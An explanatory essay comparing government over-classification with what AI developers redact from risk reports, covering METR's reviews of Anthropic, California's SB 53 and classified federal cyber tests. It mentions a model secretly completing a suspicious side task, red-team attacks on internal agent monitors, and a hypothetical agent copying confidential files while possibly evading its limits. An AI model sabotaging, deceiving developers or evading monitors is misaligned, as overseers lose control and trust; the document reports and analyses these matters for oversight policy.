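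Congress has had more success with laws that cover a single subject. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Senate committee that such laws had forced the release of records on the assassination of John F. Kennedy and on Nazi and Japanese war crimes. Blanton said the Kennedy law made agencies show that releasing a record would do harm and weigh that harm against the public's interest. In March 2023, President Biden signed a law to declassify information on the origins of COVID-19, but Blanton thought it had "a giant hole" because it left decisions about intelligence sources and methods to the executive branch.

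Fitzpatrick, who had worked on classification policy on the National Security Council staff under Obama and Trump, told senators why presidents had not acted. Obama's staff saw no need to reopen an order Obama himself had issued, and Trump's staff had other priorities. In Fitzpatrick's opinion, over-classification was a "tier three" issue that would remain a low priority until Congress required the president to put one official in charge of it.

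In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to examine whether their policies on classified information led them to classify more than necessary. They had 45 days to send the Office of Management and Budget a report recommending changes, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*. The instruction was a small part of an order mainly about sharing unclassified data within the government. In August 2025, three months after the reports were due, ISOO's director wrote to Trump that he looked forward to implementing "any reforms that you direct". A year after that, Obama's order was still in force.

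Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, thinks Congress should put the classification rules into law rather than wait for presidents to act. A commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan recommended such a law in 1997. Under her proposal, a task force under ISOO would define "damage to the national security" strictly, which is similar to an idea in a bipartisan bill of 2024. Senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify would face financial penalties, and employees who won challenges brought in good faith would receive awards, much as Goitein and Shapiro proposed.

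Harper would also let the National Archives and its declassification center release other agencies' records once they are 25 years old. Obama's staff refused them this power in 2009. Granting it would meet Aftergood's first condition for far more documents than ISCAP can handle. The archivists would probably be less cautious than the agencies, though they might be worse at recognizing a secret that still matters. The Kyl-Lott law would still slow them unless Congress changed it as well.

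To pay for more reviews, each agency would calculate what it spends on classification and spend 10 percent of that amount on declassification. If the total is $18 billion a year, as senators said in 2023, that comes to $1.8 billion. At $200,000 per person, it could employ 9,000 reviewers, compared with the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff in fiscal 2024. But agencies' cost figures are no more reliable than their counts of decisions. They told ISOO that security clearance investigations cost $1.5 billion in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had counted it differently. Harper proposes standard measures and public audits as part of the same plan. Congress would need those first, because an agency that has to spend a tenth of its reported costs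 has a reason to report less.

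## What AI developers withhold about capabilities and test results

AI developers also have to decide how much to publish about things that could do harm. Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping with biological weapons. It reports some of the results in a system card, which describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The company's own staff decide what to leave out, and they have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy.

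The most detailed evidence about these decisions concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read unredacted reports and comment publicly on what Anthropic removed. Having more evidence about Anthropic does not mean that it withholds more than its competitors.

### Marked and unmarked gaps

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic removed some passages before publication, saying it wanted to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), these passages covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how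 the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR accepted both of Anthropic's reasons and confirmed that all the redactions were marked, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

Some of the missing information did affect METR's conclusions. The report was mainly about Claude Opus 4, and METR needed to know how much more capable it was than earlier models and how much it differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarize the information Anthropic had removed about this. The public version then said that METR had received an estimate of how much more computation Anthropic had used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, but did not give the number. Readers could learn that METR found the evidence useful, but they could not judge it for themselves.

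In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 with five redactions, each explained in a footnote. It attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found these explanations mostly accurate, though one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. METR thought the public safety explanation should also have mentioned operational security, which suggests that the passage was related to how Anthropic protects its own systems. METR believed that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

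Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some answers bore directly on the evidence. The public report said that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious task alongside its normal work when told to do so. Anthropic told METR that the experiments behind this finding had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

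Anthropic had also used an automated scan to check whether the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR mentioned both facts in its review but did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave out what it disclosed only in private. Counting a report's redactions is therefore a poor way to measure how much a developer has withheld.

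A report with no marked redactions can also depend on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, but that the argument relied substantially on unpublished material. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic reported that none believed it met the threshold.

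METR obtained the survey questions and found several weaknesses. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 percent. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a more dangerous level. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR considered Anthropic's public statement inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

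Nobody could have used these survey questions to build a weapon or copy a model. Publishing them would mainly have shown readers how weak the evidence was. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. This included its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

### Scores, safeguards and other developers

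Other companies also review what METR publishes about their models. Lucas Sato of METR listed several things missing from a report that OpenAI had reviewed, apparently the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. These included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of an "assurance checklist", in which a company confirms facts that an evaluation depends on. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought such a review was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight.

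DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed much less about the safety of its v3.2 model, released in late 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model's system card did not mention any safety tests before release. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had run tests and kept the results private or had not run any. A system card with every score blacked out would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the tests took place.

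The difference matters more for v3.2 than for most American models, because DeepSeek released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek can't recall the model. Transformer wrote that v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that a developer has to discover a dangerous capability before releasing the weights.

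Information about weak safeguards can be dangerous while the weakness exists and useful to the public afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that contractors had been using Claude without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors. Announcing this while the filters were still off would have told such a person that a contractor job gave access to Claude without them.

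Anthropic later had one of its models search everything people had typed during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to misuse the model, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Readers have to trust a search that Anthropic designed and ran with its own model, but they can see what the search involved.

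Developers have also let outsiders announce that the developers' defenses had weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. In both cases, METR announced that the testers had found new vulnerabilities. The public learns from such a short announcement that the monitoring is imperfect, without attackers necessarily learning how to evade it.

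### The case for hiding what makes progress faster

In November 2026, Anthropic had to defend much larger redactions. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. If AI systems help build better AI systems, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone is ready. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models' combined benchmark scores had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

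Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the report was made public, according to a METR statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about the risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether this affected its results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, thezvi points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public can therefore read that METR found no significant obstacle to further acceleration, but cannot check which possible bottlenecks METR examined.

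To limit the damage, METR published a table of the important evidence, indicating what it could and could not discuss, and says it described in some way every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for such an important question.

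Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic did not reveal exactly what was driving the acceleration because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

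The roadmap argument resembles Judge Warren's fear that the hydrogen bomb article would help a country avoid failed approaches. A developer that knows which methods made Anthropic's research faster can skip the ones that did not. Competitors may find the same methods anyway, so secrecy probably only delays them, but Anthropic says it wants delay. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

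The same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest share sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Safety and profit both favored the redactions, so nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more. McCandlish may well have believed in both reasons.

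His safety argument is stronger for withholding the causes of the acceleration than for withholding its size. A competitor can't copy a growth rate, although a high one might persuade it to invest more in automating its own research. METR published its headline figure, but KSL reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Commercial sensitivity seems a more convincing reason than safety for restricting those estimates, unless the details would also have revealed the methods.

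KSL also reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, examined other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The redactions may have caused this, or Anthropic's own analysis may have been too cautious. Either way, for about three months, people who relied on the public report would have thought progress was slower than it was, and the company was asking for public trust on this subject.

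### What outside readers can do

METR can object to a redaction but cannot reverse it, and what it can publish depends on its agreement with each company. For METR's May 2026 review, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information or block publication, but did neither. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never come out. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact information but not block publication.

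METR had somewhat more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's announcement, which backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which nonpublic evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR says the companies removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

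METR's redaction statements therefore became more worrying between March and November 2026, at least for Anthropic. This does not prove that the company had become more secretive. Earlier reviews examined whether particular models were dangerous, a question Anthropic could usually answer without explaining how it had built them. The November report examined why Anthropic's research was getting faster, and a full answer would have been valuable to any competitor.

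Even with these limits, outside readers have changed what companies do. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes with approval Anthropic's acknowledgment that METR's questions had brought something to light and "helped accelerate some changes in our practices". The public benefits from such changes even if it never sees the evidence that led to them.

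Outside reviewers also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but companies give it free use of their models, and it needs their permission to see internal data. A company that disliked a review could decline to take part in the next one. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which suggests that it has not simply told the company what it wanted to hear. But the public cannot check how METR judged evidence that no other outsider has seen.

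Each additional organization that receives an unredacted report is also another place from which secrets can leak, and a developer has to consider this risk when deciding whether to share one. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier that year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

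Anthropic has made only a loose promise to continue outside reviews. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, calls for the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, emphasizes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and describes it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. The company also decides what the reports cover. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the August report left cyber risks out of its core threats. A reviewer who checks only a report's redactions would miss such an omission.

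### California's rules on redaction

California law now requires some disclosure. *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers frontier developers, defined as those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

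A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of these risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company may put these summaries in a system card.

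The developer may remove information from these documents only if this is necessary to protect one of the following, or to comply with federal or state law:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Here the Act requires more than Obama's order, which doesn't make an official who classifies a fact write down what damage he expects. Anthropic's footnotes to the Opus 4.6 report are roughly what the Act requires, though METR's corrections show that even a careful developer can choose an inaccurate label. The exception at the end of the clause could be important, because METR said that some of the redactions in its November report were hard to describe without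 revealing sensitive information, and a developer could falsely claim the same.

The Act has no rule for doubtful cases. On a strict reading, the word "necessary" favors publication, because a redaction is hard to call necessary if the passage may well be harmless. But the developer decides first, and a court would probably consider the question only if the state's attorney general sued.

The redaction rule also doesn't apply to what a developer never wrote into the document. Since the Act requires only summaries, a company might report that a model stayed below its danger threshold for biological weapons without giving the score. It would have no redaction to explain because it had removed nothing. METR found the same problem in Anthropic's reports, which left out some of the most informative evidence without marking the omission.

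Developers have to send some other information to the California Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The following table summarizes who receives what.

| Information | Who receives it | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework and model reports | The public | Passages removed on the permitted grounds |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models | The Office, normally every three months | Exempt from public records requests |
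| Reports of critical safety incidents | The Office, within 15 days of discovery | Exempt from public records requests |
| Full text of redacted documents | Nobody automatically | The developer keeps it for five years |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office must limit access to the reports on internal use to staff with a "specific need to know", much as agencies do with classified information. From 2027, the Office will publish an annual report on incidents. This report will include only anonymous, aggregated information and must omit anything that would compromise the same interests that justify redactions.

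Andrea Martinez points out in a law review article that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers often hold their business partners' information under nondisclosure agreements. They may therefore be unsure how to keep those agreements while telling the state what it is entitled to know.

The Act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters would probably not have qualified, since the company found no harm, stolen weights or deception by the model. Under a rule like this, the public hears about many near misses only if developers choose to disclose them.

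No official has to approve a redaction or read the full text. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents could alert the attorney general to an improper redaction. The Act prohibits companies from punishing these employees for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority when they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

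The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban could apply to a redacted report that misled readers, but the Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An honest mistake about something as uncertain as the pace of research would probably be exempt.

Finally, the California Legislature set no date after which a developer must publish what it has removed. The developer can keep a redacted passage in a system card secret forever, and may destroy the full text after five years. By contrast, if the government classifies a radar's range for ten years, the range eventually becomes public unless someone extends the term.

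### Classified tests of AI models

The federal government may soon hold its own secrets about what commercial AI models can do. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies until August 1 to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.

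The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A company that takes part can ask whether a model it is developing meets the definition. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. The order says none of this authorizes a compulsory license or approval for new models. The law firm McDermott warns in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) that the voluntary arrangements could eventually become a standard of care, meaning that courts might expect a careful company to follow them.

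Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because they could reveal which weaknesses in computer systems the NSA knows about, and because a developer that had seen them could train a model to do well or badly on them. The case for hiding the results is less clear. Publishing a high score might show criminals which model to use, but hospitals and banks would also learn that they need better defenses. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not specify when sharing is appropriate or what the recipients may repeat.

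Obama's classification order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls, produced or had produced. Suppose a developer's own test finds that a new model can break into 30 of 50 practice networks, and the NSA's test gives the same model a classified score. The developer's result meets none of the order's conditions, so officials probably cannot classify it, and the company can print it in the system card. The NSA's score belongs to the government, and the developer's employees would need a clearance to see it and could not publish it.

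A sentence such as "government testing gave similar results" is harder to judge. It contains no classified number, but anyone who also knows the figure of 30 out of 50 can estimate the NSA's score. An employee who has seen the score would face the same problem as the staff officer whose slide about half an hour's warning revealed the radar's range. The employee could avoid the risk by saying nothing about the government's test. But if the two results differed, silence would also hide the difference, which might be the most useful thing for the public to know.

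The White House order does not specify whether the list of covered frontier models is secret. It mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements in the passage about giving the government access to models, so they seem mainly meant to protect the developer's secrets from careless or dishonest officials. An agreement under the framework could still limit what the developer says about the results.

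Such an agreement would probably override California's rules. The Act lets developers remove information to protect national security or comply with federal law, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. The company could then state in its system card only that it had removed a result for national security reasons, and it could omit even that explanation if giving it would reveal the secret.

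## Which findings from government apply to AI developers

An employee who says nothing about a classified test, for fear of revealing too much, behaves much like the Justice Department officials who classified information when in doubt. If AI developers resemble government agencies in the ways that matter, the record of classification should help predict what they will withhold and which reforms will fail. That argument from analogy has four premises:

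- The people who decide what to withhold suffer if a release does harm, but lose little if they withhold something harmless.
- Outsiders cannot object to a decision about information they have never seen.
- Many decisions are doubtful, so a habit of secrecy affects a lot of information.
- In government, reforms that left incentives and outside review unchanged achieved little.

If all four hold for developers, their staff will withhold too much, even under a written rule to publish when in doubt.

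Writers on AI have drawn on government secrecy before, though for other purposes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses it to support more secrecy, calling the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for restricting sensitive AI research within constitutional limits. It notes that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, were withholding results years before the Manhattan Project. German scientists mismeasured graphite and concluded that it was a poor moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Their bomb program might have gone quite differently if they had known the correct results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more tentative and lists classification and the born-secret doctrine among the precedents that researchers still need to study.

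Critics of the White House's secret framework for testing AI models cite government precedents in arguing for openness. De Mooy (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026) points out that export-control rules have long included public performance thresholds while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Londoño (*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, 2026) thinks targeted restrictions could protect dangerous details without hiding the criteria.

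All these writers write mainly about what governments should do, so applying their findings on over-classification to a company's own system card is an inference. The Justice Department's auditors asked officials what they do when in doubt, but nobody seems to have asked developers' staff the same question.

### Who bears the costs

An official gains almost nothing by publishing a fact, but a developer can attract customers, investors and recruits by showing that its model is powerful. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* similarly argues that government agencies have less market incentive than companies to disclose security information.

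The threshold formula shows how this difference could affect what a company publishes. Suppose a company would lose 100 from a harmful publication. It would lose 20 in attention by withholding an impressive capability score, so it would publish the score unless the chance of harm were above about 17 percent. It would lose only 0.1 by withholding a safeguard's failure rate, so it would withhold the rate if the chance of harm were above about 0.1 percent. If the public would lose 100 from a harmful publication and 5 from the withholding of either result, as in the earlier example, its threshold is 4.8 percent for both. The company would then publish some scores that are too dangerous and withhold many failure rates that are harmless. Government officials, by contrast, lean toward secrecy about nearly everything.

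Some of the developers' behavior fits this pattern. Soon after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that companies were warning loudly that their models might soon help people make biological weapons. Yet Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, though it had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new models.

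Advertising a model's strengths has since become riskier. De Mooy reports that in the summer of 2026 an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and that OpenAI had to limit access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. A company that fears similar treatment has a reason to play down a high score on a cyberattack test.

Much of what developers don't publish may stay unpublished without anyone deciding to withhold it. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that laboratories could hold back safety findings for commercial reasons, but that lack of time and the small size of many findings more likely explain most unpublished work. A test result stays inside a company until somebody writes it up. In this respect, developers' information resembles born-secret nuclear data more than information classified under the president's order.

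Companies may also lawfully keep trade secrets just to make money, while officials may not classify information just to avoid embarrassment. No general standard therefore defines when a developer withholds too much, and nobody can calculate how often developers do so without first deciding what they should disclose to the public.

### What outsiders can contest

Outsiders have fewer ways to challenge a developer's secrecy than an agency's. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover private companies, and no body like ISCAP hears appeals when they refuse to release information.

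A right to request records, however, does not guarantee that the government will release much. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the White House's AI framework in August 2026 and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). At the end of October, it withheld all 30 records it had found in answer to a narrower request, including the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

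Still, Protect Democracy received an index with a date, a description and a legal ground for each withheld record, and it can ask a judge to rule on the withholdings. Readers of a system card get no such list of what the developer left out.

Hathaway asked what would happen if the government abolished classification and kept secrets in other ways, as companies do. She thought secrecy would survive but would probably become less transparent and less effective. AI developers already work without compulsory classification markings, and her prediction about transparency fits them well, since METR found that important evidence was missing from Anthropic's reports without any sign that it had been left out.

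Outsiders can use a released AI model, unlike the Air Force's radar. Researchers can measure many of the model's capabilities, so if a developer omits a score, somebody else may publish one. They can't supply missing information about models that a company uses only internally, tests with the safeguards switched off, or incidents.

### How often doubt arises, and who resolves it

Nobody has counted the doubtful cases in government or at AI companies. They are probably common at AI companies, because a test score is only a rough guide to what a criminal could do with a model. But the doubt may not last long. A radar can stay in service for decades, while a competitor may match an AI model within months. Hiding what the model can do then protects very little. The information also loses its public value quickly, since few people need test results for a model that its developer has replaced.

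Far fewer people decide what goes into a system card than decide what to classify in government. Hathaway argues that reducing over-classification means changing the split-second choices of millions of government employees and contractors. At an AI company, a chief executive who wanted staff to publish in doubtful cases could check that they did. The poor results of training and written rules in government are therefore weak evidence about whether they would work at a company. However, the executives who would enforce such a rule may also have the most to gain from ignoring it.

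The government evidence on reform is also too weak to show that only outside review works. Training, software and guides produced no clear fall in over-classification, but nobody measured it well enough to rule one out, and inspectors found no agency that had tried rewards or penalties. The best evidence for outside review is the success of ISCAP and of the Energy Department's 1995 review of its guides, which gives some reason to think that outsiders help.

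The analogy with government is therefore most convincing for information about weak safeguards and incidents, and for internal evidence, because publishing it can embarrass a developer and outsiders cannot easily check it. The analogy is least convincing for the capabilities of released models. Four invented cases illustrate how much its strength depends on the kind of information.

### A biology score near a danger threshold

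Suppose a company has promised stricter safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 60 percent of 200 questions about dangerous laboratory work. A new model gets 112 right, or 56 percent. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the model's true ability could be above or below the threshold.

Under a rule favoring secrecy, the company would report only that the model had scored below the threshold, so readers could not tell whether the score was 10 percent or 56 percent. Under a rule favoring release, the company would publish the score and perhaps the questions and the model's answers. The score alone would give an attacker little besides a reason to try this model. The answers could help an attacker much more, by showing which steps the model gets right.

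*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes that companies and government AI safety institutes keep test results more secret the closer a model is to a dangerous capability. It warns that adversaries could learn from the results and that competitors might respond by taking fewer precautions. The proposal makes sense for detailed answers that a company shares with an institute. But if companies also used it to decide what to publish, the public would learn the least when the danger was greatest. Withholding only the scores near the threshold would also partly fail to keep them secret, because readers would assume that every missing score was high.

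A short, standard summary would work better. The company would publish the score, the margin of error and the threshold, whatever the result. It would show the questions and answers to a trusted reader, who could judge whether the test was hard enough. Delaying publication would be a poor choice, because governments and laboratories need the warning when the model comes out.

### The failure rate of a safeguard

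Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get past a filter meant to block help with cyberattacks, and 30 succeed. Under a rule favoring secrecy, the company would withhold both the failure rate and the successful prompts, and it would have a commercial reason to welcome that. If the rule favored release, the company would publish both, and attackers could copy the prompts before it repaired the filter.

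Publishing the failure rate is much less dangerous than publishing the prompts. It does give attackers a reason to keep trying, since someone with an independent 3 percent chance on each attempt has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. But a determined attacker would discover this anyway, while a customer who read only that the filter had "performed well" would not find out.

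The rate is also hard to interpret alone. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either can mislead without the other. If a model helps with 80 percent of dangerous requests without its filter and 3 percent with it, a reader who sees only the second figure won't know how much the filter lowers the rate. The paper reports that companies rarely tested models both ways, and recommends compulsory disclosure to approved government bodies.

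The best option for the prompts is to delay publishing them. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that openness makes an early attack more likely but improves security over time, and that the case for secrecy can be stronger if a single attack would do enormous damage. The company could publish the failure rates immediately and the prompts once they had stopped working. A trusted reader would need to see the prompts in the meantime, because otherwise the company could postpone both the repair and the disclosure indefinitely.

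### A cyber result from a classified government test

Suppose a developer's own hacking test gives its model a moderate score, and the NSA's classified test gives a much more worrying one. Under a rule favoring secrecy, the company would withhold the NSA's score, the existence of the government's test, and perhaps its own score. Under a rule favoring release, the company would have to publish its own score and, if its agreement with the government allowed, mention the NSA's test, but it still could not publish the NSA's score.

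The government's choices matter more here than the developer's. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of the reviews or even say that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", so the public learned that a review had occurred but not what it had found. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. Voluntary statements are therefore less likely to reveal bad results.

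The government has also closed an obvious channel for public summaries. In June 2026, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

De Mooy sensibly suggests that the government classify specific technical findings, but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". Each review would end in one of a few standard outcomes, such as release with conditions or limited deployment. A hospital could then learn that the government had restricted a model without learning which networks the model could enter. Semafor compares the framework unfavorably with drug approval and car safety, where the government does not use secret tests. But it also says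 that an early look at cyber capabilities could give the government a strategic advantage worth keeping private. If announcing an outcome would reveal that advantage, the government could delay the announcement for a few weeks while defenders repaired their systems. A trusted reader with a clearance, such as a congressional committee, could check that the public summary of a review was honest, although it could not explain its conclusion to the public.

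### An incident with an unclear cause

Suppose an AI agent working inside a company copies confidential files to an outside server. Engineers stop it, but can't tell whether it misunderstood an instruction, a bug misdirected it, an intruder took control of it, or it was deliberately evading its limits.

If the company favors secrecy, it will wait to publish until it knows the cause of the event, which it may never learn. If it favors release, it may publish within days a first explanation that turns out to be wrong, along with details of a weakness that hasn't been fixed. California's reporting law may not cover an event that hurt nobody.

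Delaying publication up to a fixed limit would avoid much of the harm on both sides. The company could publish a short notice after 15 days, saying what happened and listing the explanations it was considering. It could publish a fuller account after 90 days, whether or not it had settled on an explanation. It should omit details of any weakness it had not yet fixed.

Other developers may need the information sooner if they use similar agents. Suppose five companies each have one such incident and each decides that it was probably a bug. A trusted reader who received all five reports might notice that the agents had behaved in the same way. The mosaic argument, which governments use to justify secrecy, here supports sharing, because facts that look unimportant separately can be a warning when somebody combines them, and secrecy prevents that.

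### Written reasons and outside readers

Reforms for developers would need to catch silent omissions as well as redactions. Requiring written reasons could do this if a developer had to list every relevant test it had run and give a reason for each result it withheld. The government record offers some support, since Defense Department offices dropped nearly half of the markings that GAO's auditors had questioned the need for. But agencies never tried the compulsory written explanations that the Brennan Center proposed, so nobody knows how many officials would have settled for stock phrases. The index in the AI framework lawsuit is discouraging because the government gave the same justification for 28 of the 30 records, saying that they identified trusted partners and drew on confidential customer lists. That may be true of all 28, but it gives a reader little basis for challenging any of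 them.

Letting an outside reader see the full text has more support, but the evidence comes from readers such as ISCAP, which can overrule agencies. The readers that AI developers now use lack that power. METR, for example, cannot order Anthropic to publish anything. There is less evidence from government about readers who can only criticize, though inspectors general often saw agencies accept a recommendation and then take years to carry it out.

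Public criticism may work better on a company than on a government agency, because a company's customers can leave. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's argument about automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A reviewer who can say that in public has some power, but loses much of it if the company can block the review or choose a friendlier reviewer next time.

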